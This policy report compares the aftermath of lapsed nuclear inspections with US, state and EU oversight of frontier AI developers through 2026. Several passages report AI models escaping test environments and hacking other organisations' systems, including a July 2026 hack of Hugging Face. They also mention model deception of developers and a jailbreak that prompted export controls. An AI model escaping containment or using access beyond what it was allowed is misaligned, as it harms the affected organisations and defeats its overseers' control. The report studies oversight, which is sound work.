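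Iran breached the nuclear deal in these years even though detection was close to certain. The main penalty, American sanctions, was already in force, so Iran had less to lose from each further breach. It may also have wanted the inspectors to see what it was doing, because a visible breach put pressure on Washington to restore the deal.

The inspectors still gave other governments information that satellites could not. In early 2023 they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7% at the underground plant at Fordow, and Iran called this an unintended fluctuation. In June 2025 the inspectors could still estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% to within a fraction of a kilogram.

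IAEA inspections in Iran stopped when Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025 and the United States joined in. Iran's president then put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. By November 2025 inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but not Fordow or Natanz, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. A second war began in February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that September.

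*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, describes the IAEA's most recent report, dated 13 November 2026. Inspectors worked in Iran almost daily before June 2025, but now they cannot verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They also do not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is.

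The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of nuclear material that inspectors maintain with measurements, seals and cameras. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever Iran shows them, but they may struggle to establish what happened while they were away. They have no earlier record of one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels near Isfahan. Satellite images have shown vehicles near the tunnels, but inspectors cannot tell whether the plant holds any nuclear material.

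Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. Whether or not these accusations are true, a state that expects inspection reports to help its enemies choose or justify targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. States could have the same fear about data centre inspectors, especially under a treaty that allowed its members to bomb data centres.

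### Whether the New START limits still hold

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and on some visits its inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. Both governments halted these visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

Russia refused to resume inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would respect the limits, according to Info.sk's *Dmitrij Peskov šokuje*. Regular data exchanges also broke down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

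No public evidence shows that either country has exceeded the limits since then. In August 2026 Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that open sources contained nothing to suggest the United States had passed 1,550 warheads, though it was preparing to expand its arsenal. The newspaper's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) adds that Russia has promised to stay within the limits as long as the United States does.

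It is not clear that the United States and Russia have agreed on anything. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August, but Kommersant describes the two countries as having no informal understanding either. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, says that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is far short of a limit on warheads.

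Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, so a large breach of the limit of 700 would probably become known. They can't count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. A hypothetical country with 400 missiles that carry one warhead each but could carry three could add 800 warheads without building a new missile. Crews would have to open the silos one at a time, and somebody might notice, but outsiders could only guess at the total. Even before the treaty expired, the US State Department said in its compliance report for 2024 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year.

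Restraint by the United States and Russia since February 2026 is therefore plausible but unproven, and less than a year has passed. Loading more warheads takes time, and each government may expect the other to match any increase. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control researcher, told Kommersant that the lack of a treaty could become a serious problem for Russia in the 2030s, when new American delivery systems and warheads begin to appear.

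One party's exit from a treaty can end its limits for both, as happened with the INF Treaty, which banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* notes that the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

### Motive, penalties and capacity

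| Case | Motive to break the rule | Penalty still to fear | Capacity left in place | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | To counter Iran | Continued sanctions, attack | Missile factories, a chemical industry | Inspectors who returned, then an occupying army |
| North Korea | To deter the United States | Little until the 2006 test | A reactor, a plutonium plant, used fuel | Its own announcements, visitors, seismic stations |
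| Iran | To put pressure on the United States | Few new sanctions, later attack | Centrifuges and people who could build more | Inspectors, until June 2025 |
| United States and Russia | To keep up with rivals | A matching increase by the other side | Unused space on existing missiles | Satellites and public statements, which leave warheads uncertain |

What these governments stood to lose explains their behaviour better than whether inspectors were present. Iraq rebuilt no stockpiles during four years without inspectors, when Saddam Hussein still hoped to get sanctions lifted. Iran had inspectors almost daily but enriched uranium far beyond its limit, and by 2019 it had already lost the sanctions relief it had been promised. These cases favour the enforcement view, although the penalty mattered more than the chance of detection.

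Capacity seems to have determined how quickly a state could build a weapon after inspectors left. North Korea only had to process fuel that was already in storage, while Iraq's nuclear skills had been fading since 1991 and it would have needed years. Destroying equipment before inspectors leave may therefore protect more than a promise to let them return. But four cases are too few to separate the effects of motive and capacity, which are linked because a government that badly wants a weapon will try to keep the means of making one.

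Remote monitoring worked best for things that are large, outdoors or explosive. Kerr and colleagues found that technical collection, such as satellite imagery, suits large and widespread targets, which Iraq's programmes were not, and that it gave accurate information on few of the critical questions. It was more useful when combined with inspections. For instance, analysts could learn things from watching how Iraq reacted to inspections that they could not learn from pictures of the same buildings on an ordinary day.

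### How AI training would differ

AI chips have far more legitimate uses than centrifuges do. An agreement that capped the size of training runs would probably leave most chips, data centres and engineers in place, because businesses and hospitals would still need them. Iraq's missile industry also stayed in place, and that was where Iraq broke the rules after the inspectors left. An order for 100,000 chips could be for a forbidden training run or for serving customers, and a worried rival might misread it, as the CIA misread Iraq's aluminium tubes.

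AI training is hard to detect from outside. Satellites can find a very large data centre by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. Training also doesn't produce seismic waves that distant stations could record, as an underground nuclear test does. Outsiders might learn of a breach only when the state released the model or an employee talked, and a state that wanted the model for secret military use would have no reason to release it.

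A gap in monitoring could also do more lasting damage, because somebody can copy a model's weights without changing the original. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. They would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer them in about 27 minutes. Returning inspectors can weigh the uranium left in a store, but even if they find a model's weights still in the data centre, they can't prove that there isn't another copy elsewhere.

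The damage from a stolen or hidden model is limited because running it for many users still takes a lot of chips, which inspectors can count, and because a copied model loses value as developers produce better ones. Neither limit would help much if a state needed the model for only a few tasks, or if the copied model were already dangerous.

The greatest difference may be speed. According to Finke, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The IAEA's board took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after inspectors lost access to its main nuclear sites. If an AI inspectorate were equally slow, a country could close a seven-month gap before other governments had formally agreed there was a problem.

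## What happened to US federal oversight of AI developers after the 2025 revocation

The United States provides the closest thing to a direct test on AI developers. The federal government imposed a reporting duty on them in 2023, cancelled it in January 2025 and began asking for access to their models again in 2026. The duty ended because of an election, not because the companies expelled inspectors, as North Korea did, or earned their release, as Cincinnati's police did. The selection effect that distorts most of the other evidence should therefore be small. The test is still weak because most of the oversight was voluntary, and the compulsory part was confidential and lasted less than a year.

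### What was in force in January 2025

The oldest part of this oversight was a set of eight promises that the White House obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to take steps that no law required, including having outsiders test powerful new models, sharing information about risks with governments and protecting model weights from theft.

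Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023 and did create a duty to report. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe its plans, its protections for the training run and the weights, and the model's safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

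Until the government's standards agency, NIST, had written guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests. A company that kept testing after January 2025 was therefore not still following a revoked rule, because the rule had been about reporting to the government.

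After a pilot survey in early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department did not finish the rule before Trump took office.

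In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | After 20 January 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
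|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None, only the companies' promises | Nobody cancelled them | Never formally withdrawn, and no federal body checks them |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it | No compulsory replacement |
| Proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | The same Act, on the order's instructions | Lost the order behind it | Still only a proposal in February 2026 |
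| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Voluntary agreements with an institute created under the Commerce Department's own powers | Continued | Anthropic still named the institute, now CAISI, as an outside tester in July 2026 |

The revocation ended what the government had made compulsory and left the voluntary arrangements alone. Trump could remove the reporting duty without anyone else's agreement because a president's signature alone had created it. He had less reason to end the voluntary commitments and testing agreements, because they didn't force anyone to do anything.

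The power to impose the duty also remained after the revocation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. While the Act remains in force, a president could restore the duty without a new law from Congress.

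### How well companies had kept their 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and searched each company's publications up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

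The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Seven companies showed that they tested their own models for dangerous behaviour, and eight showed that they let outsiders do so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, both through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

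Some of the study's averages could mislead. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images includes full marks for companies that make no audio or image models. The average for protecting model weights, the worst result, is 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another, because Palantir receives zero in the text and full marks in the chart of scores.

The seven companies that signed the commitments first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better, much as Downs and his co-authors suspected of states that sign treaties.

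The scores can't show whether conduct changed after the revocation, because the evidence stops three weeks before it. They also can't show how much the promises changed conduct in the first place, because there are no comparable scores from before July 2023. Scoring the companies again now would help, but a company's disclosures can change while its conduct stays the same. For example, OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators. If it stopped publishing evidence for five of those 25 but otherwise carried on as before, its score would fall from 83% to 67%.

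### What companies said once Biden had lost

Shortly after the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies that had made voluntary AI commitments under Biden whether they would keep them (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI did not answer the question but said it was committed to working with the Trump administration.

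Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected safety to become a lower priority as federal pressure eased. But Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies would probably keep investing in most of the areas the commitments covered, whatever happened to the commitments themselves.

A few months later Anthropic deleted the White House commitments from its website, apparently without announcing it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

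A company that deletes a promise may still keep it, and at least some of the promised conduct continued. In July 2026 Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments still described testing by outside organisations and linked it to other pledges, including a G7 code of conduct and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. When several pledges cover the same practice, a company can drop one without changing what it does. This overlap makes the practice more durable, but it also makes it harder to attribute the practice's survival to any one pledge.

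### Whether outsiders still tested models before release

Some outside testing continued through 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had received early access to ChatGPT Agent and had later found security flaws in the released version. Anthropic also described continuing work with CAISI, and its July 2026 page lists CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR among the organisations that have tested its models.

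This is reasonable evidence that the relationship continued after the revocation and the change of name, but much weaker evidence about how thorough the tests were. No public record lists every major release along with who tested it, for how long and with how much access, so a gradual decline would be hard to see. A developer that cut testers' time from three weeks to three days could still truthfully say that outsiders had tested its model.

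CAISI also had little money for this work. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that CAISI's operating budget was $15 million in the summer of 2026, and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the center needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI plan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical experts.

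The purpose of federal testing was changing too. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Testing can therefore continue while dropping some of its original questions.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a voluntary rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since September 2023 to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Anthropic argued that keeping such commitments would make it fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter article, replies that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

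According to the same newsletter, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now has a robust commitment not to release a model it considers highly dangerous.

Anthropic kept part of the policy. It says it publishes reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and its decisions about whether to keep developing and releasing them, and that independent outsiders review these reports. The company now makes fewer promises about its future actions but explains more of its decisions. Outsiders may learn more as a result, but they have lost a clear standard for judging those decisions.

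The episode is better evidence about whether habit sustains a promise than about reversion after an overseer leaves, since no overseer had left. The promise was more than two years old, and Anthropic had staff who worked on the policy and a public reputation for taking it seriously, but none of this protected the promise once the company thought it too burdensome. The revocation may have contributed a little, since a federal rule that bound every developer would have weakened the argument about falling behind, though the 2023 order never required anyone to pause.

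### An order that the Federal Trade Commission set aside

An overseer can also stay in place and release a company early. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of helping users produce fake customer reviews. The resulting order banned the company from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials. Such orders normally last 20 years, but in December 2025 the Commission reopened this one and set it aside.

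The Commission concluded that its original complaint against Rytr had been legally inadequate and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Under Trump's AI plan, the Commission had to review orders of this kind. It did not say that Rytr had reformed. A police department under a consent decree usually has to show that it has changed, whereas Rytr needed only a change in the Commission's leadership and priorities.

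Rytr is a small company and does not train frontier models, so the case is mainly useful as a warning about orders that depend on a single agency. The Commission is still active on AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) lists the Commission's actions against the AI companies DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims, and its inquiry into consumer chatbots. A company that publicly promises to test its models and then doesn't might also face a deception claim. That possibility gives some legal force to otherwise voluntary promises, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

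### How the government came back in 2026

CAISI extended its testing agreements beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, and in late May 2026 Trump was about to sign a new executive order on frontier models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he abruptly postponed it after the White House had invited leading AI executives, then signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. Some industry officials had pushed to cut the draft's 90-day review period to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed version set it at 30 days.

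Besides being voluntary, the new order, number 14409, selects models differently from the 2023 order. According to its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The 2023 order covered any model that was large enough, and it also required the model's developer to report any tests on biological weapons. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might therefore fall outside the 2026 review.

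The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or prior approval. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to see what companies are building without having to approve it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models over cybersecurity concerns. Axios traces the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. The president had just disclaimed any power to license models under his new order, but export controls in effect gave him another way to stop one.

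By July, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models had received what Axios calls "nods from the government" before wide release. The White House denied approving or disapproving OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6, although the release followed negotiations with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process very productive.

A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the government might have avoided export controls if it and the industry had already agreed on how to judge the severity of a jailbreak. This is one anonymous opinion, and the cancelled reporting duty alone would not have produced a severity scale. But the 2023 order also told NIST to write guidance on safety tests. If both parts had continued, officials would have had more than two years of test results to compare with the new flaw. By giving up this information in January 2025, the government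 also made its later intervention cruder.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The government next had reason to act when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed during 2026 that their models had got out of test environments and, in several cases, into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these incidents to the accord's provision that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

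The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

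Business Standard points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may want to keep the company as a client. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Five of the six companies had already promised outside testing when they signed the 2023 commitments. The sixth, xAI, was never publicly identified as a signatory. The 2026 promise goes further in one respect, because an auditor who examines a company's controls should learn more than one who only tests a finished model. But the companies would have had less need to promise outside scrutiny in 2026 if it had become ordinary practice after 2023.

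On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to announce by the same day how they will set up controls to keep models out of systems they should not enter. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

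These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no such deadlines. But a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything, and the January deadline by writing its own undemanding standards. The meeting set no penalty for missing a date.

The accord would also be easy to abandon. Trump or his successor could lose interest without revoking anything, and the public might notice only that the meetings had stopped. A multi-year contract with an auditor would offer more protection, especially if the auditor could report to the board and the company could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

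### Why some practices lasted

Habit is a weak explanation for what survived the revocation. Companies had little time to get used to the reporting duty, which was in force for less than a year and never became a quarterly routine. The best evidence for habit would be a company that kept sending its confidential reports after January 2025, but no public record shows whether any did.

State and European law better explains the documents companies publish. Anthropic says the compliance framework it published in December 2025 serves California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. But SB 53 had not taken effect when CAISI was testing OpenAI's product in 2025, and its requirement that companies publish a framework doesn't explain why a company would let federal testers in. Companies also had reason to doubt that state laws would last. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal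 Approach to AI* (2026) notes that Trump signed an order aimed at overriding them in December 2025.

Customers probably have the most influence over practices they can see. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, which market forces clearly encourage. Anthropic also gives business customers the results of independent security assessments. But few customers would notice if a company stopped testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government may be an exception because it is a buyer. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. A developer that wants contracts with these agencies has a reason to let federal experts examine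 its models.

The explanation that best fits the testing agreements is that companies expected the government to return. When asked about safety promises, OpenAI talked about its relationship with the next administration, and less than 17 months after the revocation the government was again asking for access to new models. Companies had no reporting duty to breach in the meantime, so this wasn't residual deterrence in the strict sense, but a company that had kept working with CAISI had more to show when officials started asking questions.

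Companies' fear of the government is easier to see after June 2026. Axios reports that they felt they had to keep the government happy after what had happened to Anthropic, and that even the voluntary process came with significant pressure to take part. In a separate dispute earlier that year, the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The newsletter on Anthropic's policy change says no other AI company has faced an equivalent sanction. An overseer with this much discretion can make companies cautious even where no rule applies, but companies may concentrate on whatever worries officials at the time, which in 2026 was hacking.

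Another, simpler explanation is that testing helps the companies. CAISI's experts found flaws in OpenAI's product that OpenAI wanted to fix, so it would have had a reason to welcome the testing even if it expected no new rules. If so, outside testing would continue for faults that embarrass a company or harm its customers, and would be most at risk when a bad result could delay a profitable release.

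The period without a federal reporting duty or review process was too short to tell these explanations apart. Federal oversight also never ended completely, since CAISI stayed open and the president kept the legal power to demand information. A company deciding in 2025 whether to dismiss its outside testers faced a government that had stopped requiring reports but could start again at any time.

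## Which institutions could take over the oversight of AI developers

When Trump ended the federal reporting requirement in January 2025, no US state had a law that could replace it. California has one now, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

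An institution taking over from a departing overseer needs its own legal authority, secure funding, access to models and records, staff who can judge what they see, and the power to stop or penalise a developer. None of the candidates clearly has all five. Most American candidates also risk federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

| Candidate | What it can see | Strongest power | What would end or weaken it |
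|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published documents, confidential summaries, incident reports, tips from employees | Fines of up to $1m per violation | Repeal or pre-emption |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever a developer shows an auditor it has chosen to hire | Removing an auditor's official status | Repeal, pre-emption or lack of money |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published documents and incident reports | Fines of up to $3m for repeated violations | Repeal or pre-emption |
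| Illinois's SB 315 | Results of annual outside audits | Making developers undergo an audit | Repeal or pre-emption, possibly before audits begin |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents and the models themselves | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or an order to withdraw a model | An amending law, or a Commission that leaves its powers unused |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Records they can demand, and notice of changes at OpenAI | Lawsuits, and the terms of OpenAI's restructuring | A successor with other priorities |
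| Evaluators inside companies | Much of what employees see | Warning the company or the public | The company's own decision |

### California's older laws have reached further than its AI law

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

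California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or test a model, and sets aside no money for the work. The public can't request the reports. From 2027 the office will give the legislature an anonymised annual summary, so voters may never learn which developer had an incident.

Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation of the Act. The Act protects employees who work on these risks and report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. These employees could expose a violation even if no inspector visited.

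The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone or contributes to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, stricter bill, considers that a mistake.

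Attorney General Rob Bonta used older powers instead. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a formal investigation. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices.

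No court has ruled on these claims, but the case shows that a state can act against a frontier developer without federal help or a law written for AI. Its main weakness is that Bonta sued after the damage had happened. The court will also have to decide what safe testing would have required, and both sides will need experts to explain it. If the case ended in a settlement, a judge could oversee OpenAI's compliance with its terms, much as judges supervise police departments, and could continue to do so after Bonta left office.

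Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also have authority over OpenAI because the company grew out of a charity and both officials have a duty to protect charitable assets. In October 2025 they allowed it to restructure after it accepted conditions. The charity kept control of the company, and a safety committee of the charity's board can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

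These terms come closer than anything in SB 53 to a power to stop a release. But they bind only one developer, and the committee belongs to OpenAI. If the committee approved a dangerous model, the attorneys general would have to learn of it and then judge whether the approval was unreasonable. A later attorney general could also agree to relax the conditions.

### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

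American legislators have found it easier to require safety documents than outside checks on them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, all of which call for a published safety framework. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. Of the state laws that passed, only Illinois's makes outside evaluation a firm requirement.

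CSIS observes that the strictest bills failed, while bills close to existing industry practice became law. Downs and his co-authors would call such laws shallow, and their survival would be little evidence that more demanding laws would last.

The RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the law would create an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services and allow fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the state pays for technical staff, a dedicated office can build expertise that an emergency agency receiving occasional reports probably can't.

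In September 2026 California passed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides no funding and does not require developers to hire such an organisation. Developers do have one reason to hire one, because an audit that met the standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from a model.

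The companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell certain audits without registering, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors' fees will fund the system, but only when the legislature releases the money. Legislators could therefore cut off the register's funding without repealing the law.

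Legislators also weakened the rules on auditors' independence before passing AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to its summary, the final version instead forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, and generally bans interests that would impair their independence. An auditor could apparently take a job with the developer soon after the audit ends.

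SB 813 lets a developer pay its own assessor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The assessor still has a reason to protect next year's contract. Suppose an assessor earns $2m a year from a developer that would otherwise keep it on for five more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, writing it costs the assessor an expected $4m in fees.

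Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a way to make pollution audits more accurate at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some plants received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The result may not fully apply to AI, because a second inspector can repeat a measurement at a chimney more easily than an assessment of a model that has since changed.

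At a panel in Washington in December 2026, the Utah representative Doug Fiefia said his state was also considering how to handle the conflict of interest when companies select and pay their auditors, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Using government assessors may be simpler than creating a market of private auditors. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of a federal plan that OpenAI proposed in June, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that government assessors might be faster and more independent.

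Khan also warns that the audits OpenAI proposed would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A developer could pass by weakening the framework first. SB 53 allows such a change as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Brussels has stronger powers but may not use them

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

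For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. In the earlier invented example, where the developer gains $20 million by skipping a safety test, a chance of detection just over 3% would be enough to deter it, while under SB 53 even certain detection would not be enough. According to CSIS, the EU rules also cover more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law, and the EU can designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk.

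The AI Office is therefore the strongest candidate on legal authority, access and penalties, but it is less clear how independent it can be. It is part of the Commission, which sets its budget and staffing. The Commission also negotiates trade with an American government that objects to European rules on American technology companies, and it could avoid a dispute by opening no cases. The fining powers were only four months old in December 2026, too short a time to judge whether the Commission is willing to use them.

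An order to withdraw a model from Europe would cut the developer off from European customers, but the developer could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere. Losing those customers might matter little to a company that does most of its business in the United States, though few companies would want to give up a market of around 450 million people.

### Whether a statute lasts longer than an order

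Gaikwad and colleagues compare a few AI rules from the United States, Canada and Europe and conclude that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". They argue that governments can create rights quickly by administrative directive but can also revoke them easily, while rights in statutes take longer to establish but last. Most of their examples concern governments' own use of AI, not frontier developers.

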